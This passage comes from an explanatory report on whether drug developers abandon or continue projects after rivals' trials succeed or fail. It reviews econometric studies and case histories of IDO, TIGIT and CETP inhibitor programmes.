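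In the previous section's invented example, a drug had a 79% chance of failing if its rival had failed, but only a 44% chance if its rival had succeeded. Even if each company ignored the other and stopped only when its own trial failed, exits would be far more common after a rival's failure than after a rival's success. A researcher could mistake this difference for a reaction to the rival's result.

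Similar molecules can share a flaw. Krol describes an AstraZeneca project in which all seven back-up molecules failed because of the same toxicology finding.

Studies of rival success face the opposite bias. Drugs that share a mechanism with a successful rival are more likely to succeed in their own trials, so fewer of them stop for technical reasons. This can hide the projects that stop because of competition. Common causes can also affect the market. For example, a fall in the number of hepatitis C patients made every remaining project less valuable.

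### Ways to separate reaction from coincidence

One remedy is to use exact timing. If companies are reacting to a rival's news, exits should increase soon after the news and not before it. Researchers can also look at projects too young to have results of their own. Krieger used this check to rule out separate failures as the main explanation, in data where the median Phase II trial lasted about ten quarters.

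Projects that stop soon after a rival succeeds may have stopped because of something that affected the whole industry in the same months, such as a shortage of investment. To separate the two causes, researchers need comparison projects of similar age and stage that the rival's news does not affect. Suppose the share of projects stopped each quarter rises from 2% to 5% among those competing with a newly approved drug, and from 2% to 3% among comparison projects. The estimated effect of the approval is then two percentage points, not three. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the approval. Projects testing the same mechanism in another disease would be a poor comparison group, because their developers learn from the approval too.

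Regulators' decisions also provide evidence, since neither the trailing developer nor its rival controls them. But the trailing developer can often predict a rival's approval from published trial results, and may act before the regulator does. The most informative decisions are therefore those that surprise the industry, as a rejection or delay can.

Researchers can also use structural models, which do not rely on stated reasons. They specify how companies weigh costs, technical risk and competition, find the parameter values that best reproduce the exits and trial outcomes in the data, and then calculate how many projects would have continued without competition. *Competition and Attrition in Drug Development* (Khmelnitskaya, 2021) used this method to estimate that strategic terminations make up 8.4% of all attrition on average, and as much as 35% for some diseases. The average is well below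 the shares in the table, although those cover particular stages and often leave out projects with no stated reason. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions. If the model understates technical risk, the estimated share of strategic terminations will be too high.

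## Whether a rival's success makes other drug developers stop

The most direct evidence comes from *Strategic R&D Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Rao, 2015), which used FDA decisions to study Phase III projects for 294 diseases between 1995 and 2008. A single rival launch had no clear effect on projects already in Phase III, but firms became much less likely to begin Phase III.

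### Approvals and projects already in Phase III

Rao took the projects from the Adis database and kept those of the fifteen largest firms by sales, counting only each firm's first drug for a disease. Firms spent an average of 4.6 years in Phase III. In a typical year, they continued 86.9% of projects, applied for approval for 7.6% and stopped 5.0%. Each year the FDA approved 26.2% of the drugs it had under review, rejected 2.3% and made no decision on the rest.

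The analysis compares each disease with itself over time and adjusts for the firm and the year. A disease with many patients and well-understood biology will probably have both more launches and more firms that persist. Comparing different diseases could therefore make launches seem to encourage persistence when the attractive market caused both.

The table converts Rao's coefficients into changes in the odds of continuing, which are the chance of continuing divided by the chance of stopping. This assumes they are logit coefficients, the form used elsewhere in the paper. A figure of 0.5 means the odds are half what they would be with no rival on the market. An asterisk marks a result statistically significant at the 5% level.

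| Rivals on the market | Odds of continuing Phase III, 15 largest firms | Odds of continuing, all firms | Odds of entering Phase III, 15 largest firms | Odds of entering, all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.10* | 0.15* |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.05* | 0.09* |
| 3 | 0.12* | 0.50 | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| 4 | 0.01* | 0.17 | 0.02* | 0.01* |

For the largest firms, the coefficient on one launch is −0.29, with a t-statistic of −0.49. A t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction usually indicates a clear effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from cutting the odds of continuing by about three-quarters to more than doubling them, so the result does not rule out a large effect from a single launch.

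The coefficient on three launches is −2.15 (t = −1.99), which is only just significant. If firms would otherwise stop about 5% of projects a year, an effect of this size would raise the share to about a third. But only ten of the 294 diseases had three or more launches, so the estimate is based on very few markets. When Rao included firms of all sizes, in 513 diseases, the coefficient on three launches shrank to −0.69 (t = −0.84), and the effect became significant only at six launches. Rao describes the patterns as holding in the larger sample, which is true of the results on entry but not of the effect of three launches on existing projects.

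FDA decisions are also partly predictable. The agency approved about 92% of the applications it decided, so firms may have expected a rival's approval and reacted before it came. Rao acknowledges that firms apply only when they expect to succeed, and calls this part of the analysis correlational at best.

Rejections were harder to predict, and a rival's rejection made firms much more likely to continue. The coefficient of 3.73 would multiply the odds of continuing by about 42. The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is very uncertain. Rao's figures imply only about 13 rejections in the whole sample, compared with about 150 approvals of drugs under review, and the multiple falls to about 6 in the sample with firms of all sizes.

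### New entry into Phase III

A single launch had a much clearer effect on firms that had not yet begun Phase III. It cut their odds of entering in a given year by about 90% (coefficient −2.27, t = −7.48). In the data, these firms entered at a rate of 15.3% a year, which one launch would lower to about 2%.

A project that isn't worth starting may still be worth finishing, because the firm has already paid part of the cost. Suppose Phase III costs 60 in total and a rival's launch reduces the expected payoff from 80 to 40 for each of two firms. The firm that hasn't begun Phase III should stay out, but the one with only 20 left to spend should finish.

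The size of the effect on entry is open to doubt, however. Rao's data include 3,912 yearly observations of firms that had not yet entered Phase III for a disease. If all fifteen firms had counted as possible entrants for all 294 diseases, there would have been more than 50,000. The sample therefore seems to contain only firms that eventually entered. If so, the estimate shows that firms entered later after a rival's launch, but not how many never entered. The keenest firms also tend to enter first, so those still waiting when a rival launches might have entered later anyway.

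The result also depends on comparing each disease with itself. In a separate analysis of 125 diseases, Rao instead adjusted for measured characteristics such as sales and the number of patients, and found that one launch raised the odds of entry by about two-thirds (a coefficient of 0.51, t = 2.49). The most likely explanation is that some diseases attract developers for reasons these measures miss, in which case the negative estimate is more credible. Still, because the sign changes with the method of adjustment, the evidence for the negative estimate is weaker than its t-statistic suggests.

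### What Rao's structural model adds

Rao also built a structural model to predict how firms would respond to a faster FDA. Each year, a firm in the model that has a drug in Phase III chooses whether to continue, apply for approval or stop. It considers how long it has been in Phase III, what stage its rivals have reached, and private news such as an unexpected side effect. Once its drug is on the market, the firm earns

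π + δ × (number of rivals on the market),

where π is the yearly profit of a firm with no competitors and δ is the change in profit caused by each rival. Most drugs in the data never went on sale, so Rao could not measure competition from how patients switched between them. The model infers δ from exits instead: if firms leave more often after rivals launch, competition must be costing them more.

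With π set to 1, the estimated δ is −1.26 in about three-quarters of markets and −0.80 in the rest. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the first rival would turn a profit of 1 into a loss of 0.26 in most markets and reduce it to 0.20 in the others. This is hard to believe, since several profitable drugs often treat the same disease. The estimated costs of entering Phase III, 39 in the first group and 21 in the second, are also implausible, because a firm with no competitors could earn at most 20 over the model's twenty years. So firms in the model enter only when a large random shock makes entry attractive. The estimates are therefore better evidence that competition discourages firms than of the size of the effect.

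Even the direction of the effect is less certain than the t-statistics on δ (−5.29 and −2.47) suggest. Before estimating profits, Rao estimated how firms' choices varied with their rivals' progress. Each rival launch lowered the odds of continuing rather than stopping by 18% in the first group of markets and 26% in the second, but neither drop was significant at the 5% level. Entry became more likely after a launch in both groups, and the increase was significant in the second. The strongly negative δ therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions about how firms plan ahead.

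The model also suggests that a rival can discourage a firm before the rival's drug is approved. Rao simulated faster FDA review, cutting the chance that a drug under review would still be waiting a year later from 71.6% to 31.6%. This raised the value of applying for approval by 19% when rivals were far from the market, but lowered it by 25% when one rival had already applied, because that rival would soon end any period in which the firm had the market to itself.

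These figures come from the 2015 draft. The published version, *Strategic Research and Development Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2020), still finds that faster approval would intensify competition, but emphasises a different conclusion, that more firms might enter Phase III as a result.

### How many projects competition ends

A firm may abandon a project because a rival's drug has been approved, or because too many other firms are in trials, even if none has succeeded. Khmelnitskaya's estimate that strategic terminations make up 8.4% of all attrition covers both cases, so rivals' successes alone would account for at most that share.

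To separate strategic exits from technical ones, Khmelnitskaya combined the development histories of experimental drugs with their trial results and data on how common each disease is. The trial results help show how often drugs fail for technical reasons. If drugs for two diseases did equally well in trials and could earn similar amounts, but firms quit more often where there were more competitors, a structural model would attribute the extra exits to competition.

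Khmelnitskaya then simulated an industry with no strategic withdrawals and found that new drugs would reach patients at a rate 23% higher on average. Removing 8.4% of attrition can have such a large effect because so few drugs succeed. If 10 of every 100 drugs reach the market, strategic withdrawals account for between seven and eight of the 90 failures. A 23% increase in launches is 2.3 drugs, so about 30% of the withdrawn drugs would have to succeed if firms kept developing them. On this rough calculation, the drugs that firms drop for strategic reasons are about three times as likely to succeed as the average drug entering development.

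Industry figures also suggest that competition ends a minority of projects. Rao cites a Thomson Reuters Recap count of 66 biotechnology drugs that companies abandoned in Phase III. Companies gave "pipeline prioritization" as the reason for 12% of them, or about eight drugs. That category includes drugs dropped because their market was small as well as drugs dropped because it was crowded.

Khmelnitskaya found that large subsidies for clinical trials had a larger effect for diseases with a high share of strategic exits, but a small effect on launches overall. According to a summary on Khmelnitskaya's *Working papers* page, reducing failures in late-stage trials would increase launches 50% more than an equivalent change in early trials, partly because of how firms respond to each other.

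### When a rival's progress encourages a firm

Earlier in development, a rival's progress can make a firm more willing to invest. In *Rival Signals and Project Selection*, Markou, Kavadias and Oraiopoulos studied how large drug companies chose which preclinical projects to test in people. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023), the sample covered 9,041 projects at fifteen companies between 1999 and 2016. The companies took 4,981 projects, or 55%, into trials. By the end of the study, 340 of these had won FDA approval, 3,096 had failed and 1,545 were still running.

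For each project, Markou and colleagues counted the rival projects for the same disease at each stage. They then estimated how one more rival changed the project's chances, adjusting for the company, the year, the broad area of medicine and features of the drug. The table gives the results, in percentage points, of a model that covers three steps together. An asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level.

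| Stage of one additional rival project | Chance of entering Phase I | Chance of moving from Phase I to Phase II | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | −0.4* | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Phase I | +0.5* | −1.1* | −0.5 |
| Phase II | +0.8* | +1.0* | −0.6* |
| Phase III | +0.9* | +0.4 | +1.0* |
| Regulatory stage | +0.3 | +3.4 | +5.2* |

A rival in Phase I made a company more likely to start its own Phase I trial, but made a company already in Phase I less likely to go on to Phase II. A company behind the rival could learn some information from it, while one that had caught up mainly faced competition. Markou and colleagues conclude that rivals at the same or an earlier stage tend to discourage a company, while those at a later stage encourage it.

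Each effect is small compared with the 55% of projects that entered trials, but popular diseases have many competing projects. If the effects simply added up, ten more preclinical rivals would lower a project's chance of entering Phase I by about four percentage points, and ten more rivals in Phase II would raise it by seven or eight.

The estimate for rivals closest to approval is the least precise. A rival at the regulatory stage changed the chance of entering Phase I by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −4 to +4. The positive effect may disappear at this stage because the competitor is about to take some of the market, or there may be too few drugs at this stage to measure the effect.

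Markou and colleagues recorded whether a company ever sent a drug into trials, not whether it abandoned the drug. A drug that never entered trials might have been cancelled or might have remained in the laboratory. The results therefore show which projects companies take forward, but do not directly show which ones they stop because a rival succeeded.

### Whether firms learn the right lesson

The last column of the table suggests that companies sometimes follow rivals whose progress is weak evidence about whether a drug will work. Rivals in Phases I and II made a company more likely to begin trials, but did not make its drug more likely to succeed. Only rivals that had passed Phase II were associated with a better chance of success. This makes sense, because reaching Phase I mainly shows that a drug's developer was willing to spend money, not that the drug works.

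In the main version of the analysis, the effects on success are smaller, at 0.5 percentage points for each rival in Phase III and 2.3 for each at the regulatory stage. Both are still substantial, since only about 10% of the projects that had finished trials won approval. The researchers advise companies to give little or no weight to a rival's progress until it has completed Phase II, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

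Judging success this way is difficult because only drugs that companies choose to test can succeed. If encouraging news leads a company to test weaker drugs, their failures could hide the value of the news. Markou and colleagues correct for this using two factors that they assume affect which drugs a company tests but not whether those drugs work. One is the share of its preclinical projects that the company sends into trials, and the other is a sharp fall in its share price. The assumption about share price could fail if a company in trouble also spends less on its trials.

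A common cause, such as a scientific discovery that advances every project for a disease, could also produce these patterns. The results held when Markou and colleagues compared projects within the same disease. This rules out lasting differences between diseases as the explanation, but does not by itself rule out a discovery made partway through the study period.

Developers should learn most about feasibility from rival drugs that use similar technology. Markou and colleagues divided drugs into biologics, such as antibodies, which are made using living cells, and conventional chemical drugs. On the model's scale, a rival biologic in trials encouraged the development of other biologics almost four times as much as that of chemical drugs. A rival chemical drug encouraged the development of other chemical drugs but had almost no effect on that of biologics.

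The second difference is more reliable, because the first is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for unmeasured influences shared by projects in the same disease. The categories are also very broad, since two antibodies can act on unrelated targets. The study therefore shows that technology matters, but not how a company responds to a rival drug with the same mechanism.

Market size also matters. Markou and colleagues found that preclinical rivals discouraged companies about twenty times as much in rare diseases as in common ones, on the model's scale, but found no such difference for rivals already in trials. A market with few patients has less room for another drug, but evidence that a treatment might work can be just as useful to a developer there as in a larger market.

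### Competition in drug discovery

Before a drug reaches preclinical testing, researchers have to find a promising molecule. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) studied this stage in *Racing To Invest?*, using internal data from ten large drug companies over more than 17 years. They asked whether companies raised or cut spending on a research programme in response to their rivals, as simple models of a race predict.

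Cockburn and Henderson found little sign that drug companies adjusted their research spending in response to rivals' spending. Companies' spending was only weakly correlated with that of their rivals, and the correlation disappeared after accounting for scientific opportunities open to all of them. Unexpected changes in one company's spending were not associated with changes in another's. Companies kept their spending fairly steady from year to year, perhaps because expanding or shrinking a research team is expensive.

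Companies also had better research results when their rivals did well. If each discovery simply used up part of a fixed prize, their results should have been worse. Cockburn and Henderson interpret the pattern as evidence that companies learn from each other, although a new scientific opportunity that helped several companies at once could also explain it.

Neither result proves that companies ignore their rivals, because some might spend more to catch up while others cut back, leaving little relationship on average. Cockburn and Henderson say that their findings cannot rule out strategic behaviour, and Rao similarly objects that the spending they observed may already reflect what each company expected the others to do. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that drug discovery is a winner-takes-all race in which every success elsewhere makes a company's own research less worthwhile.

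### Why a rival can encourage a start and discourage a finish

Rao seems to disagree with Markou and colleagues about the effect of rivals in Phase III. In Rao's data, one such rival cuts the odds that another firm will enter Phase III by about 69%. Markou and colleagues found that a rival in Phase III makes a company more likely to enter Phase I. They also found that, in general, rivals further ahead are encouraging, which suggests that a rival in Phase III would make entry into Phase III more likely too.

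The most likely explanation is that firms have less to learn from a rival and more to spend by the time they decide whether to begin Phase III. A firm deciding whether to begin Phase I has never tested its drug in people, so a rival's good results can greatly change its estimate of the drug's chances. It can also start with a small trial and stop later. Before Phase III, a firm already has its own Phase II results and faces the most expensive stage of development. It learns less about its own drug from the rival's progress, but that progress could still reduce the sales it needs to recover that cost.

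The number of rivals should matter too, because a firm learns less from later approvals than from the first. In Rao's estimates for the largest firms, the odds of continuing fall with each further launch up to the fourth. This fits the expected pattern, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm it, especially since the effect is weaker when smaller firms are included. Janssen's exit from hepatitis C also came after several approvals.

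Differences in technology may explain why one launch has no clear effect on projects in Phase III. Rao groups projects by disease and does not separate drugs that share the approved drug's mechanism from those that don't. An approval might encourage projects with the same mechanism and discourage those with different ones, leaving an average effect close to zero. Or it might have little effect on either, because firms near the end of development have already paid most of their costs. The two explanations lead to different predictions about which firms would quit after the first approval in a class, but Rao's data cannot distinguish between them.

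There is little direct evidence on this question. Of these studies, only Rao's estimates how a rival's approval changes the chance that a firm will stop a project already in trials. Its data end in 2008 and record decisions by year, so they cannot show whether exits rise in the months after an approval. No large study appears to have followed trailing developers before and after the first approval in a class and compared those whose drugs share the new drug's mechanism with those whose drugs do not.

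*Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2022) provides some indirect evidence. It finds that companies moved new drug development away from diseases that generic drugs (cheap copies of older medicines) already treated well, and also shifted towards biologics. This supports the view that competition affects which projects companies begin, but the arrival of a generic gives developers no new evidence that an untested approach can work.

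## What developers learn from a rival's failed trial

When a rival's drug fails, the remaining developers can expect a larger share of the market. A firm that stops its own project despite this has probably become less confident that its drug will work. Failures therefore give clearer evidence than successes of what firms learn about feasibility. A firm that carries on after a rival succeeds may have gained confidence, or it may have intended to finish anyway. A rise in exits after failures may even understate how much firms learn, because the larger potential market keeps some of them going.

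Krieger compares firms' responses to failures according to whether the rival shared their market, their technology or both.

### How a failure changes a project's value

Krieger models a firm that has paid part of the cost of a trial when a rival using the same technology fails. The firm can stop and save the remaining cost, or continue with a lower chance of success and a larger prize. Its estimate of its own chance of success is

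p = u × (public evidence) + (1 − u) × (the firm's own evidence),

where u, between 0 and 1, measures how uncertain the project still is. A rival's failure lowers only the public part, and lowers it more if the rival was treating the same disease. A mechanism that fails in one disease may still work in another, and doctors accept worse side effects for some conditions than for others.

Suppose a rival's failure lowers the public estimate by 30 percentage points if the rival was treating the same disease and by 10 if it was treating a different one. A firm with an early project (u = 0.8) would then lower its own estimate by 24 or 8 points, and a firm with a mature project (u = 0.2) by 6 or 2. Having one rival fewer helps a firm more if it had two competitors than if it had twelve.

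The model also implies that rivals using the same technology can make a risky project more attractive, because the failure of any one of them may warn the firm to quit before it has spent its whole budget.

### What happened to the projects

Krieger studied 10,639 Phase II projects across 325 disease groups. About 95% had a rival with a different mechanism fail in the same disease, 43% had a rival with the same mechanism fail in another disease, and about 10% had a rival with the same mechanism fail in the same disease. Krieger counted a failure only if the rival had reached Phase II and no drug with that mechanism had yet been approved for that disease.

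"Failure" here means discontinuation for any reason. Some rivals probably stopped for commercial reasons. Other firms would learn less about the technology from those cases, which would make the estimated response too small.

The analysis uses a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long things last. It compares projects with a rival that failed in the past two quarters to projects of the same age in the same disease without such a failure, adjusting for the year. The last column of the table applies each result to the average exit hazard of 1.2% a quarter.

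| What the failed rival shared with the project | Coefficient | Change in exit hazard | 95% confidence interval | Quarterly exit hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market and technology | 0.739 | +109% | +72% to +155% | 2.5% |
| Technology only | 0.158 | +17% | +5% to +31% | 1.4% |
| Market only | −0.048 | −5% | −14% to +5% | 1.1% |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of 0.739 multiplies the hazard by e^0.739, or about 2.1. When Krieger combines the two kinds of same-technology rival, the coefficient is 0.274. Krieger describes this as a 23% increase, but a coefficient of 0.274 corresponds to an increase of about 32%.

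Most firms carry on even after a close rival fails. At these rates, about 5% of projects would stop in the six months after such a failure, compared with 2.4% otherwise. If zombie projects also count as stopped, the same proportional increase would raise the share from 8% to about 16%.

The larger prize had a visible effect only in uncrowded markets. When a project had relatively few competitors, its developer became significantly less likely to quit after a rival drug with a different mechanism failed. This effect does not show up in the near-zero average in the last row.

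Firms also reacted less to a failure in another disease if they could expect more evidence soon. Such a failure raised the exit hazard by about 88% when relatively few other drugs with the same mechanism were still in trials, but by only 16% when there were many. After a failure in the same disease, the number of such drugs still in trials made no significant difference.

Projects that had entered Phase II after the failed rival responded to its failure about as much as projects that had entered before it, though the estimates were largest for the earlier entrants.

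### Whether firms were reacting to the news

If firms had anticipated a rival's failure, exits should have begun to rise before the announcement. Krieger found no significant rise in the three preceding quarters. For the closest rivals, the estimated increase was 4% before the news and 85% after it. The margin of error allows for an earlier rise of up to 38%, still far smaller than the later one. These rivals' whole response came within six months.

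Krieger looked only at projects too young to have finished a typical Phase II trial, to rule out the possibility that a shared flaw had made them fail in their own trials. The coefficient for the closest rivals remained significant, at between 0.7 and 0.8. The coefficient for rivals in other diseases was between 0.10 and 0.17 and lost significance in the youngest groups, so the 17% increase for these rivals is less certain than the doubling for the closest ones. A young project can still run into early safety problems of its own, but these would have to coincide closely with the rival's announcement to explain the result.

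Krieger also studied 3,195 projects in Phase III and found no significant response when rivals in Phase II failed. This fits the model, in which firms with more evidence of their own give less weight to public news. But the failed rivals were at an earlier stage, so the result does not show how Phase III developers respond when another Phase III trial fails.

A harder problem is deciding which projects share a technology, as Krieger's mislabelling of solanezumab shows. Because solanezumab is an antibody, a developer that abandoned a BACE inhibitor after solanezumab failed should count as reacting to a rival in the same market only. Yet Krieger reports that many people saw the failure as bad news for BACE inhibitors, which also target amyloid. The market-only group may therefore include some firms that lost confidence in a shared theory and others that were encouraged by the larger potential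 reward, and these reactions may roughly cancel out.

Krieger estimates that, without learning from same-technology rivals, firms would have stopped 129 fewer projects, about 5% of all exits in the sample. Their Phase II projects would have run for 1,683 more quarters in total. At $13 million for a ten-quarter trial, this would have cost $2.2 billion over 18 years. The calculation assumes firms would have started the same projects anyway, and measures money redirected rather than money saved, since some of the abandoned drugs might have worked. In the thesis version, Krieger also graded firms' decisions after rivals' failures. According to MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors' R&D failures?*, Krieger found evidence that firms could have made better choices, but called the grading system "inherently crude".

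### IDO inhibitors: firms that named a rival's failure

Several companies hoped to make existing cancer immunotherapies more effective by blocking IDO, an enzyme that can help tumours escape the immune system. In April 2018, Incyte announced that its IDO inhibitor, epacadostat, had failed in a Phase III melanoma trial. According to BioPharma Dive, adding epacadostat to Merck's immunotherapy Keytruda did not delay cancer progression compared with Keytruda alone.

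Within weeks of a rival's failed trial, NewLink decided not to start the randomised part of its own melanoma trial. NewLink Genetics' *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing to investors, says that the company would consider a different design "in the context of the failure of a competitor's trial". NewLink stressed that its drug, indoximod, acted on the same pathway as the rival's drug in a different way, but still thought the result relevant. In July, after a review that included other companies' trial data, NewLink Genetics (2018) said that it would focus the drug on other cancers, including brain tumours in children.

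Bristol-Myers Squibb paid $800 million upfront for its IDO inhibitor. Fierce Biotech's *Bristol-Myers Squibb drops phase 3 trials of $800M IDO drug* reports that the company stopped two Phase III trials, in lung cancer and in head and neck cancer, after enrolling one of a planned 1,750 patients. It also stopped recruiting for a melanoma trial with 72 of 700 patients enrolled. These trials were easy to give up because almost all of their cost was still to come.

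In the trial registry, Bristol-Myers gave the reason for stopping as "business objectives have changed". But its chief executive told analysts that the decision was based on Incyte's announcement and on data from the company's own IDO programme, BioPharma Dive reported. A researcher relying on the registry would have recorded a commercial decision and missed the role of the rival's failure.

Neither company abandoned its drug at that point. Bristol-Myers had moved back to cheaper experiments and was still recruiting for seven smaller trials. Incyte also scaled back, stopping enrollment in six other late-stage trials and turning two planned Phase III trials in lung cancer into Phase II studies.

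Scientists disagreed about what the failure meant. *Overcoming immunotherapy resistance in non-small cell lung cancer (NSCLC)* argued that the dose may have been too low and that Incyte should have tested patients' tumours for IDO first. *Updates in the Clinical Development of Epacadostat* called it premature to abandon the drug, though one of its authors had worked on an Incyte trial and received funding from Bristol-Myers. Rivals had less reason to doubt their own drugs if the dose was too low than if IDO was the wrong target.

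### TIGIT drugs: firms that waited for their own results

Drug companies developed antibodies to block TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells. Most tested these antibodies alongside an immunotherapy similar to Keytruda, often in lung cancer. The potential market was large, since Keytruda alone was earning $29.5 billion a year, according to pharmaphorum's *BeiGene abandons TIGIT antibody after lung cancer flop*.

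The table shows what happened between late 2024 and April 2026.

| Developer and drug | The developer's own results | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, tiragolumab | A lung cancer trial failed to extend survival, November 2024 | Continued a Phase III trial in liver cancer |
| Merck, vibostolimab | Two lung cancer trials stood little chance of success, December 2024 | Ended the project |
| BeiGene, ociperlimab | A lung cancer trial stood little chance of success, April 2025 | Ended the project |
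| GSK and iTeos, belrestotug | Phase II results fell short, May 2025 | Ended the project |
| Arcus and Gilead, domvanalimab | A stomach and oesophageal cancer trial failed, December 2025; a lung cancer trial failed, April 2026 | Dropped several studies after the first failure and stopped the lung cancer trial after the second |

The first three rows come mainly from OncologyPipeline's *BeiGene bows out of TIGIT* and Clinical Trials Arena. Fierce Biotech's *GSK axes $625M TIGIT drug as midphase data disappoint* reports that GSK dropped the drug because it had not delayed cancer progression as much as expected. The results for domvanalimab are in OncologyPipeline's *Another Arcus TIGIT trial flops*.

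Every company that ended a project did so after its own drug had disappointed, although the sequence of exits can look like one company after another reacting to its rivals. GSK began a Phase III trial in June 2024, the month after Merck had stopped a late-stage study of vibostolimab, according to BioSpace's *GSK, iTeos Abandon TIGIT Therapy*. GSK's data at the time were encouraging, with tumours shrinking in 63% to 77% of patients on its combination, compared with 37.5% of those on its existing immunotherapy alone.

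The most likely explanation for the cluster is that blocking TIGIT does not help these patients enough. Rivals' failures may still have influenced close decisions. GSK might have given belrestotug another chance after a mediocre result if other TIGIT drugs had been doing well.

AstraZeneca was still starting new late-stage trials of its drug rilvegostomig in April 2026. Rilvegostomig is a single antibody that blocks both TIGIT and PD-1, the protein that Keytruda targets. Because it differs from the drugs that failed, AstraZeneca may have had a reason to discount those failures. Each failure also left fewer competitors, so AstraZeneca had more to gain if its own drug succeeded.

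### CETP inhibitors: firms that continued after a dangerous result

In December 2006, Pfizer found that its heart drug torcetrapib increased the risk of death and heart problems. Pfizer had spent $800 million on the drug and expected sales of around $20 billion a year. Torcetrapib blocked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood, and other companies were developing CETP blockers too.

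*The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) describes how AstraZeneca ended its CETP project after a rival's trial failed, while Roche and Merck continued theirs. Merck slowed its programme to study the underlying biology, and within months found that its own drug did not raise blood pressure.

A rival's safety failure leaves more room for slowing down than a failure to work does. If torcetrapib's harm came from blocking CETP, every drug in the class has the problem, but if it came from something else torcetrapib does in the body, a different molecule may avoid it. In AstraZeneca's review of its own projects, which Krieger cites, about half of the safety failures in trials were linked to the drug's main target and half to other effects. A developer can often test its own drug for the suspected side effect at much lower cost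 than a full Phase III trial, so slowing down may be better than quitting or carrying on as planned.

### Whether success teaches as much as failure

In Krieger's model, a firm loses as much confidence when a rival fails as it gains when no rival fails. This simplification cannot hold in general, because a firm's confidence before a rival reports its results should already equal the average of its confidence after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The less likely outcome therefore has to change the firm's confidence more.

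In Chancellor's figures, 28% of Phase II programmes moved on to Phase III. If a rival using the same technology has a 28% chance of succeeding, its success should raise a developer's confidence about 2.6 times as much as its failure would lower it. At the end of Phase III, 55% of programmes moved on, so a rival's success there should raise confidence slightly less than its failure would lower it.

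The same reasoning applies to the value of continuing a project, including the prize. Suppose a firm's project is worth $3 million and a close rival has a 30% chance of success. If the rival's failure would make the firm quit, leaving the project worth nothing, the rival's success must make the project worth $10 million, because 30% of $10 million is $3 million. A rival's failure and success cannot both be bad news for the same project. So if a firm would quit because a close rival failed, the rival's success should encourage it, even though that success shrinks the prize.

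This argument depends on firms judging the odds correctly and knowing which rivals are in the race. It also applies only to the minority of projects that firms would stop after a rival's failure. For many other projects, a rival's failure may be good news because it removes a competitor, in which case the rival's success would be bad news.

Rao's results on FDA decisions fit this reasoning. By the time a drug reaches the FDA, firms have little left to learn about whether it works, so a rejection affects competitors mainly by raising the profits they can expect, and an approval mainly by lowering them. The FDA approved about 92% of the applications it decided, so approvals were largely expected and each should have changed competitors' prospects less than a tenth as much as a rejection. Rao found a strong response to rejections and no clear response to a single launch.

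Learning from success is also harder to detect by counting exits. A failure can double or triple an exit hazard of 1.2% a quarter, but a success can lower it by at most 1.2 percentage points. The firms that a success encourages most may start, restart or speed up a project, none of which would show up as a change in exits.

There is little direct evidence on how firms respond to both the failures and the successes of their rivals. Garzón-Vico and colleagues found that a biotechnology project was more likely to fail when related projects at other firms had failed, and less likely when they had succeeded. But they counted a project as failed if the firm ceased it, whether the firm chose to quit or the drug did not work. Related drugs would tend to succeed or fail together even if no firm paid attention to its rivals.

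A drug's failure or success in one disease seems to have little effect on projects in another. Krieger found that developers responded only slightly to failures in other diseases. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, Markou and colleagues found that a comparable drug's Phase II success in a different condition did not improve a project's chances, even within the same area of medicine.

Rivals working on the same disease usually learn more from a success than from a failure. After epacadostat failed, other companies could not tell whether the cause was the target (IDO), the dose or the choice of patients. If it had succeeded, they would have known at least one dose and one group of patients for which blocking IDO worked, and could have used both in designing their own trials.

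## How the response changes with what rivals disclose

Other companies could react to epacadostat's failure because Incyte announced it. But as many as 83% of trial results do not become public within a year of the trial's end, according to HEC Paris' *What Influences Pharmaceutical Companies to Disclose Clinical Trial Results... Or Not?*

Companies must register most trials, so a firm can usually see when a rival starts one. Successes are easier to see than failures. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, found that before 2017, companies reported 85% of successful Phase II trials within two years of completion but only 60% of unsuccessful ones. If 28% of Phase II trials succeed, in line with Chancellor's figures, a competitor that sees no report within those two years should therefore lower its estimate that the trial succeeded from 28%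 to about 13%.

### When a rival starts a trial

The start of an early trial is weak evidence that a drug works, but it can still change what other firms do. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, studied how firms changed their investment in an area of medicine after a competitor disclosed that it had started an early trial there. Disclosures by strong rivals deterred investment, while those by weak rivals encouraged it.

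The likely reason is that both kinds of start provide similar evidence of feasibility, but a strong rival is more likely to take the market. The average effect across all rivals could therefore be close to zero even if firms react strongly to each kind. This may partly explain why Markou and colleagues found only small effects for each additional rival in Phase I. However, Zhang measured investment rather than abandonment, and a deterred firm may start fewer trials without abandoning its current ones.

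### When a rival reports a success or a failure

Cunningham and colleagues also tested how firms respond to other firms' trial results. For each drug, they counted the successful and unsuccessful Phase II trials other firms had reported. They then estimated how these counts affected the monthly chance that the drug's developer would start a Phase II trial, which averaged about 1%. The table shows the change in this chance, in percentage points, when a count rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation.

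| Rivals' Phase II results | Rivals with the same mechanism | Rivals in the same therapeutic class |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | +1.65 | −1.08 |
| More failures | −1.17 | +1.86 |

The signs match feasibility learning among drugs with the same mechanism and the discouragement effect among competing treatments. The −1.08 is the least certain figure because it is significant only at the 10% level. A rival can belong to both columns, but adding the two figures would not give its net effect because a standard deviation represents a different number of trials in each column.

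Phase III results had weaker effects that tended to go in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that firms learn mostly from Phase II results, and that a Phase III success mainly signals that a competitor is about to arrive.

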